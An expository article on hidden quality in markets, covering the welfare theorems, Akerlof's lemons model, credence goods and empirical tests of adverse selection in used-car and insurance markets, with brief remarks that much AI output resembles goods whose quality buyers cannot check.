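# Hidden quality and market inefficiency: lemons, signaling, the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem, and AI output that people cannot check

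## Why competitive markets are thought to work, and what they assume about information

Hidden quality is a feature of a good that one side of a trade knows, or acts on, and the other side cannot observe before paying. For example, the seller of a used car knows the condition of its gearbox, and an applicant for health insurance knows whether they have had chest pains. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that such one-sided knowledge can stop trade altogether, and a large branch of economics has since developed to study the problem. The problem now also affects artificial intelligence, because people pay for, approve and act on AI output whose quality they cannot check.

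Economists measure the damage from hidden quality against a benchmark, a competitive market in which everyone can see what they are buying. The idea behind this benchmark comes from Adam Smith in 1776. Gerard Debreu, who helped make it rigorous, describes it in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983). In his description, many people making independent decisions do not create chaos but contribute to a social optimum. Economists can say precisely whether and when this is true.

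### The first welfare theorem

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and choices at which each consumer has the best basket of goods they can afford, each producer makes the largest profit available, and supply equals demand for every good. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Vilfredo Pareto used prices to characterize efficient states around 1900. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, working separately, gave the subject its modern form in the summer of 1950.

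Debreu calls the proof "one of the simplest in mathematical economics", and a small example contains nearly all of it. A grower has ten kilos of apples and a baker has five loaves. Suppose the market clears when apples cost $1 a kilo and loaves cost $2. Each person then has $10 to spend and buys the basket they like best among those they can afford. If both preferred another division of the same goods, each one's new basket would have to cost more than $10, since otherwise they would have bought it already. The two baskets together would then cost more than $20. But the apples and loaves are worth exactly $20 at these prices, however the two divide them, so no other division can be better for both.

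In an economy with any number of people and goods, *p* is the list of equilibrium prices, *eᵢ* is what person *i* owns at the start, and *yᵢ* is what *i* would get under another allocation that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

- If *i* strictly prefers *yᵢ*, then *p·yᵢ > p·eᵢ*, because *i* would otherwise have bought it.
- If *i* is merely as well off with *yᵢ*, then *p·yᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ*, because *i* could otherwise have bought *yᵢ* and spent the change on something better still.
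- Adding up over everyone gives *p·Σyᵢ > p·Σeᵢ*. The rival allocation costs more than people have to spend, so the economy cannot supply it.

The argument also holds when the economy includes firms. Each firm already follows its most profitable plan at these prices, so no other plan could raise the total value of goods enough to make up the difference.

The proof uses every condition of the theorem. People must always have something further they would like to buy, or the second inequality fails. They must take prices as given, and their wellbeing must depend only on their own basket, with no unpriced side effects from what others do. Markets must be complete, meaning everything people care about has a price. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates these conditions and includes one that textbooks often leave implicit: the market must price the relevant attributes of goods, or some rule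 must assign them. Perrier also points out that the theorem assumes the person who chooses is the person who benefits, an assumption that weakens once AI systems shop and negotiate on people's behalf.

The theorem does not show that a competitive outcome is fair, since an economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient. It also does not show that trading will lead to an equilibrium. Debreu cites examples by Herbert Scarf, from 1960, in which a natural process of price adjustment is unstable.

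### A separate commodity for every quality

The proof relies on the claim that a person who could afford something better would have bought it. That is true only if the person can tell which option is better. Suppose a sound hatchback and a faulty one look alike and both cost $6,000. A buyer with $6,000 prefers the sound one and can afford it, but may still buy the faulty one without being able to tell them apart. The first inequality then no longer follows from the buyer's preferences. Without it, the sum at the end of the proof no longer produces a contradiction, and a better allocation may well be feasible.

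General equilibrium theory avoids the difficulty through its definition of a commodity. Debreu explains that a commodity traditionally meant a good or service with specified physical properties, delivery date and location. On that definition the two hatchbacks are different commodities, and the theorem requires that each have its own price and that buyers can tell which one they are paying for. In 1953 Arrow added to the definition the event on which delivery depends. Wheat delivered in May if the harvest fails is then a different commodity from wheat delivered in May if it does not, and the theory of certainty extends to an uncertain world without changing the form of the model.

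Arrow's approach works for uncertainty that everyone shares and can later resolve, such as whether a harvest will fail, but not for ignorance in general. If a buyer and seller know equally little about a car's gearbox, they can trade the car as a gamble, at a price that reflects the odds they both see. But if the seller already knows the gearbox's condition, a contract that depends on that condition is worth little unless the buyer or a court can find out what it was. More competition among sellers does not solve this problem, because it does not enable buyers to recognize what they are being sold.

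### Markets as benign optimization

The theorem made markets the leading example of benign optimization, meaning a process that produces good outcomes for people even though it is not directed at anyone's good. The baker wants profit and the customer wants bread, and neither is trying to serve the general good. The proof does not assume goodwill, a supervisor, or anyone who knows what all the others want.

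Another way to see the market as an optimizer is to compare it with a planner. In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked on the planner's problem of choosing how intensively to run each production process, given limited resources, to get the most valuable output. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, works through the mathematics for an imagined economy with no human labor. The production plan meets the conditions for an optimum exactly when there are prices for the intermediate goods at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. At those prices, profit-seeking firms would have no reason to change anything, so the planner's optimum can also be an equilibrium for self-interested firms.

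McAllester likens purchases to votes on what the economy should produce, and describes the economy's response to them as a form of alignment with human value. He notes that the rich get more votes than the poor, but sets that problem aside. Hidden quality raises a different problem, because a purchase may not show what someone wants if they don't know what they are getting. The purchase of the faulty hatchback counts as a vote for faulty hatchbacks, and an economy that follows the votes will make or offer more of them.

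### Two standards of efficiency

Showing that an all-knowing planner could improve on a market's outcome is a weak criticism of the market, so economists use a second, more forgiving standard. An outcome is constrained Pareto efficient if a planner who faces the same limits on information and markets as the traders cannot help anyone without hurting someone else. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, credit the concept to Peter Diamond, in 1967, and others.

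Drunk driving shows the difference between Pareto efficiency and constrained Pareto efficiency. Insured drivers do not bear the full cost of their accidents, so they take less care than they otherwise would. A planner who could watch every driver would order the right amount of care, so the market outcome is not Pareto efficient. It is still constrained Pareto efficient if a planner who can observe no more than the insurers could not improve on it. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) gives an example that suggests how such a planner could, which is to tax alcohol. The government needs to observe only sales. The first cent of tax barely harms drinkers beyond the money they pay, which the government can return, because the drink they give up was barely worth its price to them. If the tax also prevents some accidents,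 there is a gain to share, and the untaxed market is not even constrained Pareto efficient. If no such tax or other measure existed, the outcome would be constrained Pareto efficient despite the careless driving.

### Two kinds of externality

Whether a market passes the second test depends on the side effects of people's choices. A technological externality is a direct effect of one person's or firm's action on another's wellbeing or profit, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbors' washing. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices, as when a new bakery opens and the price of bread in the town falls from $3.00 to $2.90 a loaf.

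A fall in the price of bread, unlike smoke, does not normally make a market inefficient. If the price falls by ten cents and the town buys 1,000 loaves a day, sellers take in $100 less on those loaves and buyers keep $100 more, so the change is a transfer. People also adjust what they buy and bake, but when the price change is small, these adjustments are worth almost nothing to them. An extra loaf that someone buys only because the price fell by ten cents was barely worth buying. Greenwald and Stiglitz set out this argument and its assumption that prices correctly reflect what goods cost society to provide.

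When quality is hidden, a price can also affect which sellers offer their goods, and so the average quality on the market, which matters to every buyer. In their model, Greenwald and Stiglitz list average quality alongside pollution among the things that affect a household without its having chosen them. A change in the price of used cars then moves money between buyers and sellers, whose gains and losses cancel out, but it also changes the mix of cars for sale, and the effects of that change do not cancel out. This is why they find, as a general result, that markets with imperfect information are rarely even constrained Pareto efficient.

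A numerical example from Lee and Zeckhauser shows that a pecuniary externality can do harm when an insurance market is missing, even if no quality is hidden. One group of people produces good X and an equally large group produces good Y. There are two equally likely states of the world, and X is easier to produce in the first, Y in the second. Everyone must decide beforehand how much to prepare for each state, and nobody can buy insurance. Once the state is known, they trade at competitive prices. In equilibrium, each person has an expected utility of 1.2091. If everyone prepared somewhat more for the state where their own good is easier to make, each would have 1.2106. They don't, because each person ignores how extra output would lower the price the other group pays when that group has little to sell. The gain is about an eighth of one percent, so the example proves that an improvement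 exists but gives no reason to think it is large. With other numbers, Lee and Zeckhauser find that everyone gains from the opposite change, taking less risk.

### What can be hidden, and for how long

CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, part of an economics textbook, separates hidden attributes (what a thing or person is) from hidden actions (what someone does). A health insurer that cannot tell whether an applicant smokes faces a hidden attribute, also called a hidden characteristic. This can lead to adverse selection, in which the pool gets worse because the terms of trade attract poor risks and repel good ones. An insurer that cannot see how carefully its customers drive faces a hidden action, and economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. An employer who pays home workers a fixed wage also faces a hidden action. Motor insurance can involve both problems, since it may attract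 reckless drivers and also make careful drivers less careful. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Compulsory insurance keeps good risks in the pool but does not change how people drive, whereas a monitoring device in the car does.

The other useful classification sorts goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which reveal their quality in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality remains hard to judge even after use. A wine drinker can switch after one bad bottle, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn that there was a reason to switch.

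Expert services are the standard case. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask a mechanic for the old part after a replacement. A customer can see that the repaired car runs but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. That leaves room for undertreatment (a cheap repair that does not solve the problem), overtreatment (an expensive repair when a cheap one would have worked) and overcharging (a cheap repair at the price of an expensive one).

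Some evidence suggests that experts take advantage of what their customers don't know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also cite an American survey that classified more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. The Swiss comparison is only suggestive, because physicians and their families may differ from other patients in their health and willingness to have surgery, as well as in what they know.

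AI output falls into all of these classes. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card can look at it first. Someone who runs a faulty script finds out when it crashes. A buyer who knows no mathematics can use a computer to check a proof written in a formal language, provided that the formal statement is the one the buyer wanted. Much of the rest is like the mechanic's repair. People ask for a summary of a long contract because they do not want to read the contract, and a missing clause may cause no trouble for years. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, point out that AI systems already supply medical, financial and tax advice, which are textbook credence goods when humans provide them.

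In all these cases, sellers still seek profit, buyers still choose what looks best to them for the money, and competition still rewards whatever buyers choose. But buyers can no longer recognize the thing they want. Does the optimizing process that made markets look benign still serve people when quality is hidden?

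## How hidden quality can stop trade: Akerlof's market for lemons

At worst, hidden quality stops all trade, even when nearly every trade would benefit both sides. Akerlof (1970) describes such a market in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. A lemon is American slang for a defective car. He chose cars because they are easy to picture, and cautions that the example is neither important nor realistic.

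Akerlof begins by asking why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. His explanation is that sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do, whereas the usual explanation is the pleasure of owning something new. Anyone who buys a new car risks getting a lemon. After a few months of driving, the owner has a good idea whether the car is one, but a second-hand buyer does not. If used cars sold for the same price as new ones, everyone with a lemon would sell it and try another new car. Used cars must therefore be cheaper, and the owner of a good one cannot get what it is worth. Many such owners keep their cars, so the cars for sale are worse on average than the cars on the road.

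### A market in which no price works

The full model has two groups of people. The first group owns *N* cars, whose quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x*, and a member of the second group values it at 1.5*x*. Every car except the worthless one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so ideally they would all change hands. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale, so all cars sell at one price, *p*. Akerlof also assumes that nobody minds risk, so buyers care only about average quality.

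The result takes four steps:

1. An owner sells only if the car is worth no more to them than the price, so the cars for sale are those with *x* between 0 and *p*.
2. Quality runs evenly over that range, so the average car for sale has quality *p*/2.
3. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*.
4. Since 0.75*p* is less than *p* at every positive price, nobody buys.

Suppose one unit of quality is worth $10,000, and cars sell for $10,000. The cars for sale are then worth $5,000 to their owners on average, and $7,500 to buyers. If the price falls to $7,500, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth only $5,625 to buyers on average. Each time the price is cut to what buyers will pay, it falls by another quarter, and after ten cuts it is about $560. Raising the price does not help either, because each extra dollar brings in better cars but adds only 75 cents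 to what buyers think the average car is worth. Above $20,000, raising the price adds nothing to that value, because every car is already for sale.

Akerlof compares this with a market in which owners know as little about their own cars as buyers do. Each owner then values a car at the average quality, 1, and each buyer values it at 1.5, so any price in between benefits both. If buyers have enough money, all *N* cars are sold, for an average gain of half a unit per car and a total gain of *N*/2. All of that gain is lost when only the owners know the quality of their cars. Buyers know no more in this second market than in the first, but trade is possible because owners know less and so cannot hold back the best cars.

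According to Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, trade may go up or down as sellers learn more. Better-informed sellers make buyers more wary, but their information can also change how many sellers want to sell. Better information for buyers always improves trade, as long as demand falls when the price rises.

### Why collapse is only one possible outcome

Three journals rejected Akerlof's paper before a fourth accepted it. Two found the subject trivial. The third objected, as Akerlof (2003) recalls in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, that if the paper was correct, no goods could be traded, and yet people trade eggs and other farm products of many grades. Akerlof calls this an exaggeration of his claim, but it still raises the question of how much the collapse depends on his particular numbers.

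Whether trade stops depends heavily on the assumed range of quality. Suppose quality runs evenly from *a* to *a* + 1 instead of starting at zero, and a car of quality *x* is still worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* within that range, the average car for sale has quality (*a* + *p*)/2, which is worth 0.75(*a* + *p*) to a buyer. Buyers are willing to pay *p* as long as it is no more than 3*a*. If buyers outnumber cars, they bid the price up to that limit.

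| Quality of the worst car (*a*) | Price | Share of cars sold | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |

When the worst car has quality 0.25, only the worse half of the cars sells, which produces a third of the possible gains. Wilson points out in *Adverse Selection*, a 2008 encyclopedia entry, that this is the wrong half to sell. Buyers gain most from the best cars, so if only half sell, it should be the better half. When the worst car has quality 0.5, every car sells and none of the gains are lost, even though buyers still cannot tell one car from another.

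Whether any trade survives depends on the worst item in the pool. In Akerlof's version, the worst car is worthless to everyone, so nobody gains from trading it. If it has some value, a buyer who was sure of getting the worst car would still pay more than its owner wants for it, so at least the lowest-quality cars sell. How many better cars also sell depends on how large the gains from trade are compared with the differences in quality. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Adverse Selection* (2005) gives an example in which cars are worth between $2,000 and $6,000 to their owners and 20 percent more to buyers. The price settles at $3,000 and a quarter of the cars sell. If buyers valued the same cars 50 percent more than their owners, all of them would sell.

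When the numbers are close, small details can decide whether a market unravels. CORE Econ describes ten cars worth $0, $1,000 and so on up to $9,000 to buyers. Each owner will accept anything above half of what their car is worth to buyers. Buyers offer the average value, $4,500. The owner of the best car wants more than that and drops out, which lowers the average to $4,000. Then the next owner drops out, and so on until only the worthless car is left. This is the unraveling that people associate with Akerlof's model, but it begins because one owner refuses an offer of exactly half. If owners accepted exactly half, all ten cars would sell at $4,500.

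*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for Akerlof's Nobel Prize, gives a simpler test for a market with only two grades of car. Good cars leave the market if their owners value them above what buyers would pay for an average car. Suppose good cars are worth $8,000 to owners and $9,000 to buyers, and lemons are worth $2,000 to owners and $3,000 to buyers. If one car in ten is a lemon, buyers will pay up to $8,400 for an average car, and both grades sell. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only $6,000, and the good cars leave the market. This happens whenever more than one car in six is a lemon. The lemons sell in either case, because buyers value them more than their owners do.

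In insurance, the equivalent of the worthless car is a person who is certain to suffer the loss. An insurer would have to charge that person the full amount of the loss, so the policy would be useless to them. Someone with a 90 percent chance of a loss still faces some risk and will pay more than their expected claims to remove it. If nobody in the pool is a worse risk, an insurer can profitably sell to them. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, proves that the market closes completely if and only if no one will pay the pooled cost of covering themselves and everyone riskier. That requires the pool to include people whose loss is certain, or arbitrarily close to certain. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2017), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, extend the condition to other markets with adverse selection. A new seller cannot make a profit if no buyer will pay more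 than the average cost of serving everyone at least as eager to buy.

A market can also disappear without harming anyone. In another of Rasmusen's examples, buyers and sellers place the same value on any given car, and trade shrinks to almost nothing. No gains are lost, because it makes no difference who owns the cars. The damage from hidden quality depends on what the missing trades would have been worth.

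### How the outcome depends on who sets the price

Akerlof looks for a price at which supply equals demand but does not describe how the market would reach it. Wilson's *The Nature of Equilibrium in Markets with Adverse Selection* (1980) compares markets in which an auctioneer, the buyers, or the sellers set the price. Only the market with an auctioneer is sure to have a single price at which supply equals demand.

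An example from Wilson's encyclopedia entry, put into dollars, shows what can happen. There are 100 cars. Half are lemons, worth $1,000 to their owners and $1,500 to buyers, and half are good cars, worth $2,000 and $3,000. If there are 120 buyers, an auctioneer could balance supply and demand at any of three prices:

- At $1,500, only the lemons sell.
- At $2,000, owners of good cars don't mind whether they sell or not. If half of them do, the average car is worth exactly $2,000 to a buyer.
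- At $2,250, every car sells.

Buyers break even at all three prices, while owners do better at the higher ones. A market that settles at $1,500 therefore leaves some owners worse off than a higher price would, and nobody better off. If buyers set the prices, the market would not stay at $1,500, because a buyer who offered $2,100 would attract good cars as well as lemons and get a car worth $2,250 on average. How often markets have more than one equilibrium price is unclear. Rose's *Equilibrium and Adverse Selection* (1993) shows that there is only one if quality follows some standard statistical distribution. Quality in this example does not, because the cars fall into two separate groups, lemons and good cars.

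Suppose there are only 60 buyers. An auctioneer would set a price of $1,500, at which only lemons sell and buyers gain nothing. Buyers who set the price themselves would offer just over $2,000. All 100 owners would then want to sell, but 40 would be unable to. In an ordinary market, buyers would respond to this excess of sellers by offering less. Here a lower offer would drive away owners of good cars, and there are not enough lemons for all 60 buyers to get one cheaply. Wilson notes that Stiglitz and Weiss used the same reasoning in 1981 to explain why banks may turn away borrowers instead of charging a higher interest rate, which would put off the safer ones.

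A legal minimum price can make everyone better off. With 60 buyers and a minimum of $2,100, each buyer gains $150 on average. The owner of a lemon has a 60 percent chance of making $1,100, or $660 on average, instead of a certain $500 at the auctioneer's price. The owner of a good car has a 60 percent chance of making $100 instead of nothing. A government could set this minimum without knowing the quality of any particular car, so the auctioneer's outcome is not even constrained Pareto efficient.

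When sellers set the price and buyers are plentiful again, the price can reveal quality. Owners of lemons might ask $1,500 and sell every time, while owners of good cars ask $3,000 and sell at most a quarter of the time. An owner of a lemon has no reason to copy the higher price, since a one-in-four chance of making $2,000 is no better than a certain $500. Buyers can then trust that a $3,000 car is good, but at least three-quarters of the good cars stay unsold. Wilson admits it is not obvious how buyers and sellers would come to expect this pattern.

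### Insurance, dishonesty and concentrated power

Akerlof devotes more than half of his paper to applications, starting with medical insurance for Americans over 65. He argues that as the premium rises, the people who still buy are those who feel increasingly sure that they will need treatment. Their claims push up the cost of the policy, so there may be no premium high enough to cover it. In that case no company could afford to sell to older people, even if each of them were willing to pay their own expected cost. Akerlof saw this as a major argument for Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

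Akerlof supports the argument with a 1956 survey of 2,809 families. Hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 percent of those over 65, although the demand for health insurance rises with age. This is weak evidence for adverse selection, because many Americans had group insurance through their jobs, as he notes, and people over 65 are less likely to have a job. And if mainly sick people had kept their insurance, insured men over 65 should have had higher medical expenses than uninsured men, but theirs were lower ($70 against $80). Akerlof reads these figures as a sign that insurers were especially wary of covering older people. If so, insurers may have been picking out the healthy ones. More recent tests of adverse selection use data better suited to telling these explanations apart.

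The model can also be used to measure the harm from dishonesty. Besides the money that cheated customers lose, this includes the business that honest sellers lose when buyers expect to be cheated and stay away. In Akerlof's example, misrepresentation causes a loss of half a unit of utility per car and cuts the market from *N* cars to none. No buyer loses money to a cheat, because no one buys a car, so the whole loss comes from honest trades that never happen. This result doesn't require anyone to lie, only that owners know their cars' quality and decide whether to sell.

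Akerlof compares his result to Gresham's law, the old rule that bad money drives out good. If a worn silver coin and a full-weight one buy the same amount of bread, people spend the worn one and keep the other. Bad cars likewise drive out good ones because both sell at the same price. He considers the analogy incomplete because buyer and seller can presumably both tell a good coin from a bad one, while only the seller can tell a good car from a bad one.

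Sellers also have too little reason to supply good products. When buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for raising one product's quality goes to the other sellers in the group. Akerlof applies this to employers who cannot observe individual skill and treat race as a rough guide to it. Even employers who are not prejudiced may then turn away capable members of a minority. Members of that minority have less reason to get training, because it mainly raises the group's average.

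Private remedies such as guarantees and brand names can restore some of the lost trade. Akerlof warns that the institutions providing them tend to be large and can lead to "concentrations of power" that have harmful effects. His main example is India, where investors feared that unfamiliar companies would swindle them. Entrepreneurs therefore turned to established firms called managing agencies, whose reputation reassured investors. By the 1960s these agencies controlled about 66 percent of the assets of India's public limited companies.

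Village moneylenders had a similar advantage on a smaller scale. They charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent interest, while the best customers of big-city banks paid 6 to 10 percent. An outsider could not simply borrow in the city and undercut the local moneylender, because the villagers who came for loans would be mostly those the moneylender knew not to trust.

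## What tests of adverse selection find, and why many markets do not unravel

Real used-car markets have not collapsed the way the market in Akerlof's model does. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove 1993) cites a count of about 16 million used cars bought by Americans in 1986. Economists who test for adverse selection therefore look for partial damage, such as cars for sale that are worse than similar cars whose owners keep them, or insurance customers who make more claims than similar people with less insurance. They find adverse selection in some markets and not in others, and the losses they have measured are often small, though most of these tests can only cover markets that exist.

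### Used cars

Tests on cars compare either quality or prices, as *The Market for Used Cars* explains. If the lemons model holds, cars that change hands should be worse than average, and cars from sellers who tend to offload lemons should sell for less than others that look the same.

Eric Bond's *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model* (1982) used a 1977 government survey of American trucks to compare pickups bought used with pickups of the same age and mileage that were still with their first owner. If people mostly sell bad trucks, the ones bought used should need more major repairs. Bond found no such difference. In a 1984 follow-up he found one, but only among older trucks. Even a clear difference would not have proved that sellers had fooled anyone, since a buyer may knowingly take a truck in poor shape because it is cheap.

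Genesove used prices instead. He asks the reader to imagine two people selling apples. One, who hates apples and has inherited an orchard, sells good and bad ones together. The other, who loves apples and has few trees, sells only the bad ones. A buyer who cannot tell good apples from bad should pay the first seller more.

His version of the orchard owner was a dealer who sold both new and used cars. Customers who bought a new car often traded in an old one that the dealer did not want to keep in stock. In Genesove's survey, these dealers sold other dealers an average of 55 percent of the 1984 cars they took in, compared with 28 percent for dealers who sold only used cars. The two groups hardly differed for cars from 1987 and 1988. If adverse selection was at work, new-car dealers should therefore get more for their 1984 cars at a wholesale auction, where dealers buy from one another, and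 about the same for recent ones. Bidders at the auction could easily miss hidden faults, because each car was on the block for about a minute and a half and they could look under the hood but not test the brakes.

Genesove recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989. New-car dealers got 17 percent more for 1984 cars, or about $400, but not significantly more for 1987 and 1988 cars. This fits the prediction, but he also expected a premium for 1985 cars and did not find a significant one. The 1984 premium shrank to 14 percent once he allowed for an extra premium on older cars with a single previous owner. Taking 1984 and 1985 together, results this strong would turn up about 11 percent of the time without any adverse selection, and he calls this weak evidence.

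Buyers can see some of a used car's defects but not others, and a test that adds up all repairs mixes the two. Peterson and Schneider (2014), in *Adverse selection in the used-car market*, therefore examine a car's parts separately. They find adverse selection in engines and transmissions, and in air-conditioning during the colder months, when buyers have little reason to switch it on. Body condition also affects which cars people sell, but buyers and sellers can both see rust, so Peterson and Schneider count this as sorting, in which a shabby car passes to someone who minds it less. These results are better evidence for Akerlof's mechanism than a difference in total repairs, because the adverse selection appears in parts that are hard to inspect.

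Because owners choose which cars to sell, a used car that looks good can be the riskier purchase. *Beautiful Lemons* presents a model in which used cars of higher visible quality have lower hidden quality, and supports it with data on prices and repairs. An owner who cares about looks will sell a scruffy car even if its engine is sound. If that owner sells a car that still looks good, it is more likely to have a hidden fault.

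### Whether riskier people buy more insurance

The usual test for adverse selection in insurance is the positive-correlation test, which compares people who look identical to the insurer and therefore face the same prices. Any who privately know they are riskier should buy more coverage and later make more claims. The main difficulty is that moral hazard produces the same correlation, even if nobody had private information when they bought the policy.

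Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, applied the test to French drivers who had held a license for only a few years. The drivers chose between the legal minimum, which pays for damage to others, and more comprehensive coverage. Chiappori and Salanié used what insurers knew about each driver to predict who would buy the comprehensive policy and who would have an accident. Drivers who bought more coverage than predicted did not have more accidents than predicted. Adverse selection and moral hazard would both raise the correlation between coverage and accidents, so a result near zero is evidence against both unless something else lowers it. However, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extended the test to more general conditions and found a positive correlation in a French data set.

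Annuities give a cleaner test. The buyer of an annuity pays a lump sum and receives an income for life, so the bad risks for the insurer are people who live long. Moral hazard matters less here, because having an annuity will make few people live much longer. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) studied 42,054 annuities that a large British company sold between 1981 and 1998. The company set its prices by age and sex alone, so they did not reflect whatever else buyers knew about their own health.

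Finkelstein and Poterba found no substantial difference in mortality between buyers of large and small annuities. Most earlier studies had looked only at the amount of insurance, and that test would have found little sign of adverse selection here. But people who chose payments that rise over time lived longer than other buyers, and people who chose a guarantee, under which the company keeps paying their estate for some years after an early death, died sooner. Both choices make sense for someone with private knowledge of their health. The company's prices also reflected these differences.

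Selection also affects who buys an annuity at all. Finkelstein and Poterba report that a typical 65-year-old man who buys one voluntarily has a life expectancy 20 percent longer than a typical man of that age. For a person of average health, the expected payments are worth only 80 to 85 percent of the price. Adverse selection seems to explain about half of the shortfall, and the rest is mostly the insurer's costs. Adverse selection therefore makes annuities a worse deal, but it probably does not explain why so few people buy them. Finkelstein and Poterba cite an estimate that a person with no other annuity income could gain from buying one even if it paid back only 75 percent of the price.

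### How much harm the selection does

Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, documented a case of unraveling. Harvard University had been paying much of the extra cost of its most generous health plan. In 1995 it began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee chose, so anyone who wanted the generous plan had to pay the full difference. Younger and healthier employees moved to cheaper plans. Those who stayed cost more to insure on average, so the premium rose and more people left. Within three years the plan had closed.

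Harvard's employees still had insurance, but they could no longer buy the most generous kind. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss from adverse selection at 2 to 4 percent of what health spending had been before the change. They also found that competition between the plans cut premiums by 5 to 8 percent, although some of that saving may have come out of insurers' profits.

Most markets don't collapse so visibly. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, developed a way to measure the loss in a market that still works. It requires the same policy to be on sale at several prices, for reasons that have nothing to do with the customers' health. The method then has four steps:

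1. The share of people who buy at each price gives the demand curve, which shows what the last person to join is willing to pay.
2. The average claims of the people who buy at each price give the average-cost curve. If average claims rise with the price, there is adverse selection, because the people who drop out are the cheap ones. Moral hazard cannot explain the slope, since everyone in the comparison has the same coverage.
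3. The change in total claims as more people join gives the marginal cost, which is what the last person to join costs the insurer.
4. Competing insurers charge the average cost, because that is where they break even. It would be efficient for everyone to buy who values the policy at more than their own cost. Under adverse selection the last person to join costs less than the average, so the price is too high and too few people buy.

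They applied the method to employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, who could pay extra for a more generous health plan. Managers of different business units had set different prices for the extra coverage. In a competitive market, it would cost about $463 a year, and 62 percent of employees would buy it. At the efficient price of about $264, 76 percent would.

The first person the higher price keeps out would pay $463 for coverage that costs about $326 to provide, a loss of $137. The loss shrinks steadily to zero for the others, so it averages about $69 for each of the 14 employees in every hundred who go without. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen put the loss at $9.55 a year when averaged over all employees. But their method takes the two plans as given, so this figure would not include any harm that arose if adverse selection had prevented a better plan from being offered.

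The Finance Act of 1956, which changed British tax law, provides a similar test for annuities. It made them cheaper, which should have attracted people who did not expect to live long enough to profit from them at the old price. *Adverse selection in the UK annuity market and the 1956 Finance Act* reports some evidence that it did, since mortality among annuitants rose. The change also led companies to develop new products for people with shorter life expectancies, which makes the result harder to interpret.

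Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf show in *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information* that the harm from adverse selection cannot be inferred from the kind of pattern Finkelstein and Poterba found, because it also depends on how much people value the options they give up. Even when the correlation is strong, selection may do little harm if buyers hardly care which version of a policy they have. For guarantees on British annuities, Einav and his coauthors estimate a loss of about £127 million a year, or roughly 2 percent of the money that people put into annuities.

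### Applicants whom insurers turn away

Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest for-profit health insurers in the United States turned down about one in seven people who applied for individual coverage. Hendren's *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013) explains why an insurer would refuse a sick applicant instead of charging more. Even when the insurer knows that an applicant is sick, it cannot set a profitable price if the applicant knows much better how sick they are.

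His explanation rests on the no-trade condition, under which nobody will pay the pooled cost of covering themselves and everyone riskier. Suppose a person has a chance *p* of a loss, and an extra dollar is worth *r* times as much to them after the loss as without it. For a dollar of coverage, they will give up as much as *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) dollars in the event that no loss happens. If the average risk of this person and everyone riskier is *m*, an insurer needs *m*/(1 − *m*) dollars to break even. There is no trade if, for every *p* in the group,

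*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *m*/(1 − *m*).

For example, let *r* be 1.5. In a healthy group whose risks run evenly from 4 to 6 percent, the safest person will pay 6.3 cents and the pooled price is 5.3 cents, so everyone can buy. In a sick group whose risks run evenly from 10 to 100 percent, nobody will pay the pooled price:

| Own risk | Will pay for $1 of coverage | Average risk of this person and everyone riskier | Pooled price |
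|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.17 | 55% | $1.22 |
| 50% | $1.50 | 75% | $3.00 |
| 90% | $13.50 | 95% | $19.00 |

The amounts can exceed a dollar because the customer pays only if the loss does not happen, which is unlikely for someone at 90 percent risk. Raising the premium doesn't help the insurer here, because at any premium the people who accept cost more than they pay.

Hendren tested the explanation on long-term care, disability and life insurance. He used a large survey that asks older Americans how likely they think they are to enter a nursing home, to have to stop working because of their health, or to die within a certain number of years. Later rounds record what happened to them. He applied insurers' rules to work out which respondents they would have rejected. Those respondents' answers predicted much that an insurer could not have worked out from their records. He found much less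 private information among the people insurers would have accepted. His estimates suggest that the rejected group's private information was enough to close the market to them.

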